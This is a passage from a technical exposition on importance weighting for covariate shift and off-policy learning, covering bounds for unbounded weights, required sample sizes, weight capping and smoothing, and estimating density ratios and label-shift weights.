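For t above s/(2ε), the proof does not use the sample and counts all of Pr[Z > t] as error. In this range 2εt/s is greater than 1, so Pr[Z > t] is at most (2εt/s) · Pr[Z > t]. Integrating over t shows that this part contributes at most εs.

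Another use of Cauchy-Schwarz merges the last two contributions. With s replaced by √d2, the result is

R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + √d2 · ε · ( ½ + √(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) )

Since ε is of order 1/√m, the margin shrinks at the usual rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The logarithm comes from the middle range. If we know only that the second moment is finite, Pr[Z > t] may fall off almost as slowly as 1/t², so its square root may fall off almost as slowly as 1/t, whose integral grows logarithmically.

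The 2010 theorem has a slower rate:

R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4) · √d2 · (C/m)^(3/8)

The exponent 3/8 seems to come from simplifying the formula, not from the weights. The 2010 paper says that a more precise version converges faster "at the expense of readability". Replacing the logarithmic factor with √2 · ε^(−1/4), which is larger when ε is small, changes the margin from order ε to order ε^(3/4). Since ε is of order m^(−1/2), this gives m^(−3/8), and the constant is exactly 2^(5/4).

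The difference is considerable for large samples. The table below is for straight lines in the plane (p = 3), with δ = 0.05 and d2 = 1.59, which is the value of d2 when one coordinate has r = 0.75 and the other does not change.

| Examples | One fixed model, Bernstein | All lines, 2010 bound | All lines, 2013 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0031 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
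| 100,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

Both bounds for the whole class are much wider than the margin for a single model. Some of the extra width is unavoidable when choosing among infinitely many lines, but much of it probably comes from the proof, which loses a constant factor at almost every step.

A finite moment of order above 2 removes the logarithm, because the tail probabilities then fall fast enough for the integral of their square root to be finite. But the constant grows without limit as the order approaches 2. At r = 0.75, the weights have finite moments only up to order 2.29, and the bound without the logarithm, using order 2.2, is tighter only above roughly 20 million examples.

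### When the second moment is infinite

The same proof still gives a guarantee if only a moment of some order α between 1 and 2 is finite. The relative deviation bound then has Pr[Z > t] to the power 1/α in place of the square root, and ε is of order m^(−(α−1)/α). Hölder's inequality does the work of Cauchy-Schwarz. The resulting margin is, up to a logarithm, proportional to

(mean of w^α)^(1/α) · m^(−(α−1)/α)

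The exponent is the usual one half at α = 2. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero, and more data hardly improves the guarantee. This makes sense because the mean of w is always 1, so knowing that the first moment is finite gives no information about how far apart P and Q are.

For normal distributions with the same centre, the mean of w^α under Q is r^α / √(1 − α(1 − r²)), so it is finite when α is below 1/(1 − r²). Metelli and colleagues derive the same condition from the probability density of the weights and write it as α < σ_P²/(σ_P² − σ_Q²). At α = 2 it requires σ_P² < 2σ_Q², which is the 0.707 boundary again. Their main text gives the condition for a finite variance as σ_P < 2σ_Q, which would allow ratios down to 0.5. This conflicts with their formula and appears to be a mistake.

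As α approaches its upper limit, 1/α approaches 1 − r², so the exponent (α − 1)/α approaches r² and the margin shrinks almost as fast as m^(−r²).

| r = σ_Q/σ_P | Largest weight | Moments are finite below order | d2 | Margin shrinks like | Data needed to halve the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 1.10 | infinite | m^(−0.09) | 2,200 times as much |
| 0.5 | none | 1.33 | infinite | m^(−0.25) | 16 times as much |
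| 0.75 | none | 2.29 | 1.59 | m^(−0.5) | 4 times as much |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | every order | 1.07 | m^(−0.5) | 4 times as much |

The first row fits the simulation in which 5,000 points were not enough. The slow rate is also inherent to the problem, not a weakness of the proof. The farthest of m examples from Q lies about σ_Q√(2 ln m) from the centre, or r√(2 ln m) in units of σ_P. The probability that P produces an input beyond that distance is roughly exp(−r² ln m) = m^(−r²). A model that fails on exactly the inputs beyond the farthest example therefore has a risk of about m^(−r²) but a weighted empirical risk of zero. At r = 0.3, about 23% of P lies beyond the farthest of 10,000 examples, and reducing this to 5% would take more than ten billion examples.

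### How many examples are enough

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives the number of examples needed to make the weighted average accurate with high probability, rather than to make its mean squared error small. If log w stays close to its mean under P, which is the relative entropy KL, about exp(KL) examples are necessary and sufficient.

The theorem has two parts. If m = exp(KL + t), the mean absolute error of the weighted average of a loss in [0,1] is at most

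e^(−t/4) + 2√( Pr_P[ log w > KL + t/2 ] )

If m = exp(KL − t), the average weight in the sample, which should be 1, reaches one half with probability at most

e^(−t/2) + 2 Pr_P[ log w ≤ KL − t/2 ]

The worst case is again the model that is wrong on every input.

Both parts follow from splitting the weights at a level a. For the first part, let a = exp(KL + t/2). The weights below a have a second moment of at most a, so their average has a standard deviation of at most √(a/m) = e^(−t/4). The weights above a contribute Pr_P[w > a] to the true mean, and at worst the sample gets this contribution wrong. For the second part, let a = exp(KL − t/2). Since w has mean 1, each example has a weight above a with probability at most 1/a, so the probability that any of the m examples does is at most m/a = e^(−t/2). If none does, the sample average includes only weights of at most a, which contribute Pr_P[w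 ≤ a] to the true mean.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose Q and P are normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with Q centred at 0 and P at 3. The relative entropy is 4.5, so exp(KL) is about 90, while d2 is exp(9), or about 8,100. We can judge these as estimates of the number of examples needed by calculating how far into P a sample from Q reaches. If we approximate the highest point in a sample of m examples by the value that a draw from Q exceeds with probability 1/m, then 90 examples reach only the lowest 24% of P, about 740 reach half of it, and 8,100 reach three quarters.

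Neither number is a precise requirement here, and the theorem doesn't imply that exp(KL) is. Under P, log w has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3, so it often falls far from its mean, and a deviation of 3 in log w corresponds to a factor of 20 in the number of examples. The theorem becomes sharper as the distance between the centres grows, because the mean of log w grows with the square of the distance and the standard deviation only in proportion to it. If the centres are 10 apart, reaching half of P takes about 1.3 × 10²³ examples. exp(KL) is 5 × 10²¹, which is too low by a factor of 25, and d2 is 3 × 10⁴³, which is too high by a factor of 10²⁰.

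The second moment is so large because of inputs that hardly ever occur. For centres 3 apart, w²Q is d2 times a normal density centred at 6. About 84% of d2 comes from inputs above 5, which Q produces once in 3.5 million draws. So in nearly all samples of 8,100 examples, the weighted average is more precise than its variance implies. This doesn't contradict the lower bound in terms of d2, which applies only when the weights have a maximum and m is large enough for a sample to include weights close to it.

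exp(KL) can also mislead in the other direction. For normal distributions with the same centre and r = 0.3, it is only 47. That many examples do reach about half of P, but the next 10,000 extend this only to 77%. The standard deviation of log w under P is 7.2 while its mean is 3.9, so the theorem is nearly empty in this case. Even where log w is well concentrated, the first part of the theorem makes the error shrink only like m^(−1/4), as Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond exponential tilting*. The relative entropy is useful for finding the sample size at which importance sampling starts to work, but it says little about the precision that a larger sample will achieve.

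### Rare events

An estimate of a rare event's probability needs a small relative error, since an absolute error of 0.001 is useless if the probability is one in a million. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of the theorem for this case, in which P restricted to the event takes the place of P. If one samples from P itself, the required sample size is 1 divided by the probability of the event, which is the average number of draws needed to see the event once. A proposal distribution is meant to reduce this number by making the event common in the sample.

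Li and colleagues compared the two measures for the classic proposal distribution for rare events under normally distributed noise, which moves the centre of the noise to the most likely way for the event to happen. As the noise strength ε_n goes to zero and the event becomes rarer, the sample size required for a fixed relative error grows like 1/√ε_n under both measures. If the boundary of the event is flat, the size from the relative entropy is 2/e, or about 74%, of the size from the second moment at a relative error of one standard deviation. If the boundary is curved, the percentage is lower.

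This agreement is much closer than for the two normal distributions with centres far apart, probably because the log-weights are less spread out. In the rare-event problem, the variance of log w under the restricted target approaches a constant, which is 1 for a flat boundary, while for the shifted distributions it keeps growing with the distance. The agreement also fails when the boundary bends strongly towards the centre of the noise, because the second moment becomes infinite while the relative entropy remains finite. Li and colleagues give an example of the same effect, in which P is normal with variance 1 and the proposal distribution has variance 1/2. The proposal's standard deviation is then exactly at the 0.707 boundary, where d2 is infinite, but the relative entropy is finite for the event that the value exceeds any given level.

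### Why the estimate is usually too low

The weighted empirical risk is unbiased, but its errors can be asymmetric. In the earlier example of normal distributions with centres 3 apart, half of P lies above 3, but Q exceeds 3 only once in 740 draws on average. With m = 100, 87% of samples therefore contain no point above 3. The average weight has a true mean of 1, but it averages 0.50 in those samples and about 4.5 in the other 13%. It is correct on average because the rare large overestimates offset the frequent smaller underestimates.

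The 2010 paper by Cortes and colleagues describes an extreme case in which the distance between the centres is so large compared with ln m that all the weights in the sample are almost certainly close to zero. The estimated probabilities of any event and its opposite are then both negligible, although the true probabilities add up to 1. Even a model that errs on every input would have an estimated risk close to zero.

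The usual check for this is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from the same examples and stop once it is small. The check fails because the largest weights are missing from the sample, which is also why the effective sample size failed for the bank's 100 records. In the 87% of samples without a point above 3, the estimated standard error is typically 0.33 or less, while the true standard error is 9.0.

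Chatterjee and Diaconis turned this observation into a theorem. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every P, Q and loss, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below the tolerance. The number of examples needed can be arbitrarily large, so a sample must sometimes pass the test when it is far too small. The sample size in the theorem is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a problem in principle. Their simulation of 100 coin tosses is more realistic. Q has a fair coin and P has a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, which makes exp(KL) about 3,700 and d2 about 2.8 million. They estimated a quantity that is always 1, so they knew the actual error. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for all samples up to a million and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

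They suggest checking instead the share of the total weight held by the heaviest example, averaged over repeated samples. If this share is below, say, 1%, they consider the sample large enough. The check would work for the normal distributions with centres 3 apart. With 100 examples, the largest weight is typically about 18 and the total is usually below 50, so one example holds more than a third of the weight. But they also give a counterexample in which Q is uniform over N inputs, and P gives about half of its probability to one input and spreads the rest evenly over the others. That input has a weight of about N/2, and the others each have a weight of ½. If N is a million, a sample of 10,000 will miss that input 99% of the time, and then all the weights are equal and each example holds 0.01% of the total.

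In this counterexample the average weight is 0.5 instead of 1, so anyone who knows the exact weights can see that half of P is missing. This check only detects large omissions. If the sample misses inputs that make up 1% of P, the average weight will be around 0.99, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary sampling variation, and the model could be wrong on every one of those inputs.

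## Capping, smoothing and normalizing the weights

A few very large weights cause most of the imprecision in a weighted average, so people who use importance weighting often shrink them. In general, they replace w with another positive function u of the input and compute

R̂_u(h) = (1/m) Σ u(xᵢ) L_h(xᵢ)

The mean of this estimate under Q is E_Q[u L_h], which usually differs from R(h). The estimate therefore has a bias, an error that more data doesn't remove, but its variance can be much smaller. Adding and subtracting E_Q[u L_h] separates the two kinds of error:

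R(h) − R̂_u(h) = E_Q[(w − u) L_h] + ( E_Q[u L_h] − R̂_u(h) )

The first term is the bias. The second is sampling error, which a bound for unbounded losses can limit. Cortes and colleagues combined the two in 2010. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all models in a class of pseudo-dimension p,

|R(h) − R̂_u(h)| ≤ |E_Q[(w − u) L_h]| + 2^(5/4) · S · (C/m)^(3/8)

Here C is p ln(2em/p) + ln(4/δ), as before, and S is the larger of √E_Q[u² L_h²] and the same quantity computed from the sample. The theorem requires a finite second moment of u, not of w, so it also covers cases where d2 is infinite. The bias is zero when u = w. If u = 1, the estimate is the plain average, S is at most 1, and the bias is the difference between the two risks, about 3 points for the bank.

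Nobody knows the loss of every model in advance, but the bias is never more than the mean of |w − u| under Q. Cortes and colleagues therefore suggest choosing u from some family to minimize

E_Q|w − u| + γ √E_Q[u²]

where γ sets the price of variance. It should be large for small samples and small for large ones.

### A cap for a single model

The simplest choice is to replace every weight above a threshold t with t, so that u = min(w, t). Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, report that the first work on this method, truncated importance sampling, proved that the estimate converges to the right value and satisfies a central limit theorem. A bound for a fixed sample size takes a few steps to prove.

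Capping removes w − t from each weight above t. Since (w − 2t)² is never negative, w − t is at most w²/(4t). Averaging under Q shows that the cap lowers the mean of the estimate by at most d2/(4t). The capped weighted loss lies between 0 and t, and its second moment is at most d2, so Bernstein's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂_t(h) + d2/(4t) + 2t ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √( 2 d2 ln(1/δ)/m )

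A higher cap reduces the second term on the right and increases the third. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

t = √( 3 d2 m / (8 ln(1/δ)) )

The margin is then (1 + 1/√3) √(2 d2 ln(1/δ)/m), where the factor 1 + 1/√3 is about 1.58. It shrinks like 1/√m and does not depend on the maximum weight.

For normal distributions with the same centre and r = σ_Q/σ_P = 0.75, d2 is 1.59. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the best cap is about 45 and the margin is 0.049. But the uncapped weighted average already had a margin of 0.031 when Q was narrower than P, as it is here, so the cap only adds bias.

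Its benefit is in the opposite direction, which training needs for the best model in the class. A cap can only lower the mean, so the bias term drops out:

R̂_t(h) ≤ R(h) + 2t ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √( 2 d2 ln(1/δ)/m )

At δ = 0.001, Cantelli's inequality gave a margin of 0.40 without a cap. The formula gives a cap of about 29 at that δ, and the margin with this cap is 0.060.

The cap in the formula grows with √m, so the bias disappears as data accumulate. For the bank's 10,000 records the cap is 48, which has no effect because no weight exceeds 10. For 100 records the cap is 4.8, and the mean of the estimate falls from 8.5% to 6.4%. The derivation also requires choosing the cap t before seeing the sample. Trying 20 caps and keeping the best is still valid, but the union bound then adds ln 20 to ln(1/δ).

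The argument extends to weights whose second moment is infinite. If only a moment of order α between 1 and 2 is finite, a cap proportional to m^(1/α) gives a margin of order m^(−(α−1)/α), which is the rate from the previous section without its logarithm. At r = 0.3 the margin still shrinks no faster than about m^(−0.09), so a cap can't make up for a source distribution that is much too narrow.

### Why capping failed in an experiment

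Cortes and colleagues compared no weights, full weights, capped weights, and weights averaged within quantiles on their task with mixtures of normal distributions in the plane, at the ratio of 0.75 for which importance weighting works. To average within quantiles, one sorts the examples by weight, divides them into groups of equal size, and gives every example the average weight of its group. This is ordinary importance weighting when each group has one example, and no weighting when there is a single group. The researchers chose the number of groups by ten-fold cross-validation.

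The quantile weights converged faster than the full weights. Capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. According to the paper, large weights can be critical to good performance, and caps will probably help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from errors in estimating w.

The table gives example values for the one-dimensional case with r = 0.75. For each of five choices of u, it lists the second moment of u, the largest bias that any loss in [0,1] could produce, and the main term of the one-sided Bernstein margin at δ = 0.05.

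| Weights | Second moment of u | Largest possible bias | Margin, m = 100 | Margin, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1.59 | 0 | 0.309 | 0.031 |
| Capped at 45 | 1.42 | 0.0005 | 0.292 | 0.029 |
| Top 1% averaged | 1.30 | 0.010 | 0.279 | 0.028 |
| Top 1% capped | 1.12 | 0.021 | 0.259 | 0.026 |
| No weights | 1.00 | 0.138 | 0.245 | 0.024 |

Capping the top 1% of weights sets the cap at 3.2, far below the 45 from the formula. The capped examples represent 5.3% of P and lose two fifths of their weight. With 10,000 examples, the cap narrows the margin by 0.005 but could add a bias of 0.021. With 100 examples, it narrows the margin by 0.05, so it could be worthwhile. The heaviest examples mattered even more in the experiment, because they were nearly the only evidence about the half of P that Q rarely samples.

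Averaging the weights within quantiles keeps each group's total weight and only redistributes it among the members. The resulting bias depends on how the weight and the loss vary together inside a group, and it is zero if the loss is constant there. This may be why averaging did better than capping, but the evidence is one synthetic task that the paper describes as preliminary. The general limit on the bias from capping can be loose. In the table, for a cap of 45, d2/(4t) is 0.009, about 18 times the largest bias that can occur. Elvira and Martino describe another method, which fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest weights and uses the fit to stabilize them.

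### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Another common change is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples:

R̂_n(h) = Σ w(xᵢ) L_h(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)

Self-normalized importance sampling divides the weighted average loss by the average weight in the sample. Elvira and Martino explain that the method came from problems in which P is known only up to a constant factor. The average weight estimates that factor, so the division cancels it. The normalized weights sum to 1, so the estimate of a loss in [0,1] stays in [0,1]. The estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

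If w̄ is the average weight in the sample, then R̂_w(h) = w̄ · R̂_n(h), so the two estimates differ only as much as w̄ differs from 1. With d2 = 1.59 and 10,000 examples, w̄ is typically within 0.008 of 1, so the estimates typically differ by less than 1%.

Cortes and colleagues prove a formal version for single weights. A normalized weight differs from w/m by at most |1 − w̄|, which their general theorem bounds when d2 is finite. The bound is weak, since it is about 0.26 in this example while the normalized weights are about 1/10,000.

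Normalizing helps most where the loss is nearly constant, as it is for the always-wrong model. For the bank's model, it reduces the variance in large samples from about 0.43/m to 0.38/m. But normalizing can't replace missing data. In a sample that contains only applicants with a credit history, it raises the bank's estimate from 4.5% to just 5%, still far below the true risk.

When P and Q are normal distributions with distant centres, the weights in the sample are negligible. Normalizing makes them sum to 1, but Cortes and colleagues note that the heaviest example tends to outweigh all the others combined.

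### Learning from logged decisions

Much of the recent work on altered weights concerns logged decisions. A website sees a context x, such as a visitor, and its current policy picks an action a, such as an advertisement, with probability π₀(a|x). It then records a cost c between −1 and 0, where −1 could stand for a click and 0 for none. The goal of off-policy learning is to find a better policy π from this log. The weight is the ratio of the new probability of the action to the old one:

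w = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

The contexts have the same distribution under both policies, so the weights only have to correct for the difference in actions. If the website records the probabilities with which it chose its actions, the weights are known exactly, which is rarely true for covariate shift.

The weights can still be large. Suppose the old policy picks uniformly among 100 actions, and the new one always picks the same action in a given context. The weight is then 100 for one record in a hundred and 0 for the rest, so d2 is 100 and the effective sample size is 1% of the log.

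The effect of shrinking the weights depends on the sign of the costs. With losses in [0,1], a cap lowers the estimate and makes a model look better than it is. Here every term w · c is negative or zero, so a cap moves the estimate towards zero and makes the policy look worse. This pessimism may cause the website to miss an improvement, but it keeps the website from favouring a policy because of one lucky click on an unlikely advertisement.

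*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) and *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) compare several ways to shrink the weights. In the table, both records have a cost of −1. The heavy record has an old probability of 0.01 and a new one of 0.9, so w = 90. The ordinary record has 0.5 for both, so w = 1.

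| Method | Replacement for w | Setting | Heavy record, w = 90 | Ordinary record, w = 1 | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the weight | min(w, t) | t = 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Floor on the old probability | π / max(π₀, τ) | τ = 0.05 | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| Exponential smoothing | π / π₀^α | α = 0.7 | 22.6 | 0.81 | none |
| Implicit exploration | π / (π₀ + γ) | γ = 0.05 | 15 | 0.91 | 20 |
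| Harmonic | w / ((1 − λ)w + λ) | λ = 0.95 | 16.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | ln(1 + λw) / λ | λ = 0.1 | 23.0 | 0.95 | none |

For costs other than −1, logarithmic smoothing replaces the whole product w · c with −ln(1 − λwc)/λ. This barely changes small products and acts as a soft cap at about 1/λ.

### A bound that uses only the mean

Logarithmic smoothing has an unusually simple guarantee. For a fixed policy π and a fixed λ, each factor 1 − λwᵢcᵢ is at least 1, and its mean is 1 − λR(π). The records are independent, so the mean of the product of all m factors is (1 − λR(π))^m. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − λR) ≤ −λR gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

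R(π) ≤ −(1/(λm)) Σ ln(1 − λwᵢcᵢ) + ln(1/δ)/(λm)

The proof does not require a maximum weight or a finite second moment. The bound also holds if the old policy never took some of the actions that π would take, because those actions can only add to π's reward.

Sakhi and colleagues found the estimator by looking for the tightest bound in a large family. Their bounds use moments computed from the sample and cover every replacement for w · c that lies between w · c and 0. If the bound uses only the second moment, the best replacement caps the product of the weight and the size of the cost at 1/λ. The usual practice of capping the weight alone is therefore optimal only when every cost is 0 or −1. If the bound uses all the moments, the best choice is to leave w · c unchanged, and the bound takes the logarithmic form. They prove that, for every λ, this logarithmic bound is at least as tight as both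 the bound with the cap and the existing bound for implicit exploration.

The second moment returns when one asks how pessimistic the estimate can be. Its bias is at most λ times the mean of (wc)²/(1 − λwc). With the best λ, the error in either direction is at most

2 √( E[w²c²] ln(2/δ) / m )

For a second moment of 1.59, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.048. The two-sided capping bound is 0.054. The smooth method improves the constant but not the dependence on the second moment or on m.

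The added term ln(1/δ)/(λm) is the same for every policy in a finite set, so the policy with the lowest smoothed estimate also has the lowest bound. If the log covers the actions of the best policy in the set, choosing the policy with the lowest estimate gives a risk that exceeds the best policy's by at most a term of order 1/√m. The log's coverage of the other policies doesn't matter, because poor coverage makes them look worse.

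### How much the choice of weights matters

Sakhi and colleagues tested the bounds on classification datasets that they turned into logged decisions. The policy guesses a label, and the log records only whether the guess earned a reward. The table gives the relative gap between the bound and the true risk for one dataset.

| Records | Self-normalized | Cap, older Bernstein bound | Cap, new bound | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
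|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.364 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 2,048 | 0.649 | 0.441 | 0.197 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

A gap of 1 means the bound is 0, which is trivially true for costs that are never positive. Logarithmic smoothing gives the tightest bound throughout, and it also did best across about 500 scenarios on 11 datasets. But most of the improvement over the older bound for capped weights comes from the better proof, since the new bound is almost as tight with capped weights.

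A second test compared methods for choosing among four policies in 110 cases, with the four including the flawed policy that had collected the data. Selecting by the plain or the self-normalized estimate sometimes led to a policy worse than the flawed one, but selecting by an upper bound never did. Selecting by the bound for logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as selecting by the self-normalized estimate.

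Training a policy requires a guarantee that holds for infinitely many policies at once. Both groups use PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover every probability mixture of models. In these bounds, ln|H| is replaced by the relative entropy between the learned mixture and a reference mixture fixed before seeing the data. For this purpose, Sakhi and colleagues smooth only the old probability, using −(π/λ) ln(1 − λc/π₀). Across 200 scenarios, the policies trained this way closed 37% of the gap between the old policy and a perfect one, and their bounds guaranteed 26%. The guarantee was substantially better than those of the competing methods, but implicit exploration produced equally good policies.

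Aouali and colleagues asked whether such gains came from the choice of weights or the training objective, because earlier comparisons had changed both at once. They proved one PAC-Bayes bound for any replacement weight that depends only on π and π₀. It doesn't cover self-normalized weights, which depend on the whole sample. Like the 2010 theorem, the bound has a bias term and a second-moment term, both computable from the log. When the replacement weights have a maximum, the bound is of order 1/√m plus the bias. Exponentially smoothed weights have no maximum, so that rate doesn't follow automatically.

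They then trained policies on two image datasets with the same objective for every method. A floor on the old probability, implicit exploration and exponential smoothing performed about equally well, and harmonic weights did worse. With a simplified objective, exponential smoothing was slightly ahead. Every method matched the best result for at least one setting of its parameter. When they trained on the bound itself, they tuned one of its parameters to the data, although the theorem requires a value fixed in advance.

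In his thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) makes the same correction to his own earlier result that exponential smoothing beat capping by a wide margin. Each method had used its own objective, and he now attributes most of the gain to the objective. On datasets with up to a million actions, smoothing's advantage was modest. The best α depended on the old policy. An α of about 0.7 worked best when that policy performed poorly or moderately well, and the full weights (α = 1) also did well when the old policy was good.

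### Collecting new data

Shrinking the weights does not change the logged data. In *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, Haddouche and Sakhi (2026) add to the data by deploying each improved policy, logging its decisions and training again on everything collected so far. They started from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, kept the total number of decisions fixed and varied the number of deployments. The table shows the final policy's average reward, which cannot exceed 0.8 because the rewards are noisy.

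| Deployments | 10 labels, logarithmic smoothing | 10 labels, adjusted version | 100 labels, logarithmic smoothing | 100 labels, adjusted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The bound for logarithmic smoothing contains the mean of πc²/π₀² under the old policy, which doesn't go to zero even if the old policy is already the best one. The adjusted estimator replaces λc/π₀ inside the logarithm with λc/(π₀(1 + λc)) and estimates how much the new policy improves on the policies that collected the data. The corresponding term in its bound does go to zero as those policies approach the best one.

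With b decisions per deployment and k deployments, the error of the adjusted method is of order 1/(√b · k^α) for any α below 1, compared with 1/√(bk) for the original. The faster rate requires a gap between the best and second-best actions in some fraction of contexts. Both rates also require every policy to give the best action at least some fixed probability C in every context. This means the theory for repeated deployment again assumes a maximum weight, 1/C, but only for the best policy.

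The gains from new data were much larger than the differences between ways of shrinking the weights. More deployments raised the average reward from 0.197 to 0.508, while adjusting the weights added at most 0.05. With 100 labels and a uniform starting policy, any policy that always picks one label has an effective sample size of 1% of the first log. Each deployment makes good actions more common in the log, which reduces the weights of the policies worth considering.

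## Weights that must be estimated from data

The bank doesn't know its weights, unlike a website that logs its own decisions. It must estimate how much more or less common each type of applicant has become by comparing its records of past customers with new applications.

Let ŵ be an estimate of w that comes from data other than the m labelled training examples. It is one more replacement for the true weight, so for a loss in [0,1] its bias is at most the mean absolute error of the weights, E_Q|w − ŵ|. If ŵ has mean 1 under Q, the one-sided Bernstein bound for a single model becomes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

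R(h) ≤ R̂_ŵ(h) + E_Q|w − ŵ| + 2 ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √( 2 E_Q[ŵ²] ln(1/δ)/m )

When w and ŵ both have mean 1, ŵ overestimates w by the same total amount as it underestimates it, so the bound needs only half of E_Q|w − ŵ|. More labelled examples shrink the sampling terms, but the weight error shrinks only with more data for estimating ŵ.

Suppose the bank has 200 new applications, and 24 of them, or 12%, come from people without a credit history. The true share is 10%, and an error of two percentage points is typical for a sample of 200. The bank then gives this group a weight of 12 instead of 10 and everyone else 0.89 instead of 0.91. The mean absolute error in the weights is 0.04, which is more than the 0.033 sampling error from the bank's 10,000 labelled records. This model's estimated risk changes by less, rising from 8.5% to 9.2%.

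The error term can also be written as an average over the target distribution. Because Q(x)·w(x) = P(x),

E_Q|w − ŵ| = E_P|1 − ŵ/w|

which is the average relative error of the weights under P. Inputs with large weights are rare under Q, but their errors count in proportion to how common the inputs are under P.

### A classifier or a least-squares fit

One way to estimate w is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Mix equal numbers of both and let s(x) be the probability that an input x came from the target. By Bayes' rule s = P/(P + Q), so

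w(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x))

The formula requires no labels and works with any classifier that outputs good probabilities, but it magnifies errors when s is close to 1. The table shows the effect of an error of only 0.01 in the classifier's probability.

| True weight | Correct probability s | Estimated weight, s too low by 0.01 | Estimated weight, s too high by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
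| 10 | 0.909 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 33 | 103 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 49 | none, since s would exceed 1 |

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, note that density ratio estimates have no built-in maximum and that the theory for them typically assumes a simple parametric form for the true ratio.

The other way is to fit the ratio directly by least squares. Minimizing the squared error ½E_Q[(ŵ − w)²] seems to require knowing w, but expanding the square gives

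½E_Q[ŵ²] − E_P[ŵ] + ½E_Q[w²]

because E_Q[ŵw] = E_P[ŵ]. The last term doesn't depend on ŵ, and samples from Q and P are enough to estimate the others. A small squared error also guarantees a small mean absolute error, which is never more than the root mean squared error.

For a group of inputs that all receive the same weight a, the sample version of this objective is ½f_Q a² − f_P a, where f_Q and f_P are the group's shares of the source and target samples. Its minimum is at a = f_P/f_Q. If the source sample contains nobody from the group, f_Q is zero, and raising a lowers the objective without limit. With 100 records, the bank would face this problem 37% of the time.

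Both methods depend on how many source inputs fall in a region. If a region holds 1% of P and has a weight of 100, it holds 0.01% of Q. A sample of 10,000 source inputs would contain about one from that region, which is too few to estimate its frequency well. Restricting ŵ to smooth functions helps by using data from neighbouring regions, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on how well the smoothness assumption holds.

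### From weight errors to the trained model

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyses how errors in the weights affect the model that training returns. A set of slides on this work, *Sample Selection Bias Correction* (Rostamizadeh, Cortes and colleagues), gives the example of a disease classifier trained on people who volunteered for a test. Volunteers are probably at higher risk than the general population, so an unweighted average over them is misleading.

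The 2008 analysis covers two estimators. Cluster-based estimation groups similar inputs and gives each group a single weight, as the bank does with its two groups. Kernel mean matching chooses the weights so that the weighted average of many features over the source inputs matches their average over the target inputs. The analysis relies on the training algorithm being distributionally stable, which means that a small change in the weights on the examples leads to a model with nearly the same losses. This generalizes an older notion of stability that considers only the replacement of a single example. If the algorithm is stable, accurate weights therefore yield a model with nearly the same losses as exact weights would. Without stability, a small error in the weights might lead to a very different model.

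The accuracy of kernel mean matching depends on how smooth the relation between input and label is. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (Lam, Li and Prusty, 2020) summarizes the known rates for estimating the average label under P when the weights are bounded. With n examples from each distribution, the error is of order n^(−1/2) if the relation belongs to the kernel's function class. For rougher relations it is of order n^(−θ/(2θ+4)), where θ measures smoothness. At θ = 2 this rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

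### Label shift

Estimating the weights is much easier under label shift, where the class frequencies differ between P and Q but the distribution of inputs within each class is the same. For example, a disease may be more common in one country than another but cause the same symptoms in both. The weight then depends only on the label, w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), so with k classes there are only k numbers to estimate.

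The target sample has no labels, so one can't simply count the classes. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, build on an earlier method that uses the predictions of an existing classifier h₀. Let C_ij be the probability under Q that h₀ predicts class i and the true class is j. Since h₀ makes the same mistakes within each class under P, the frequency of the prediction i in the target population is

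P(h₀ = i) = Σ_j C_ij w(j)

The labelled source data give C, the unlabelled target inputs give the left side, and solving k linear equations gives the weights.

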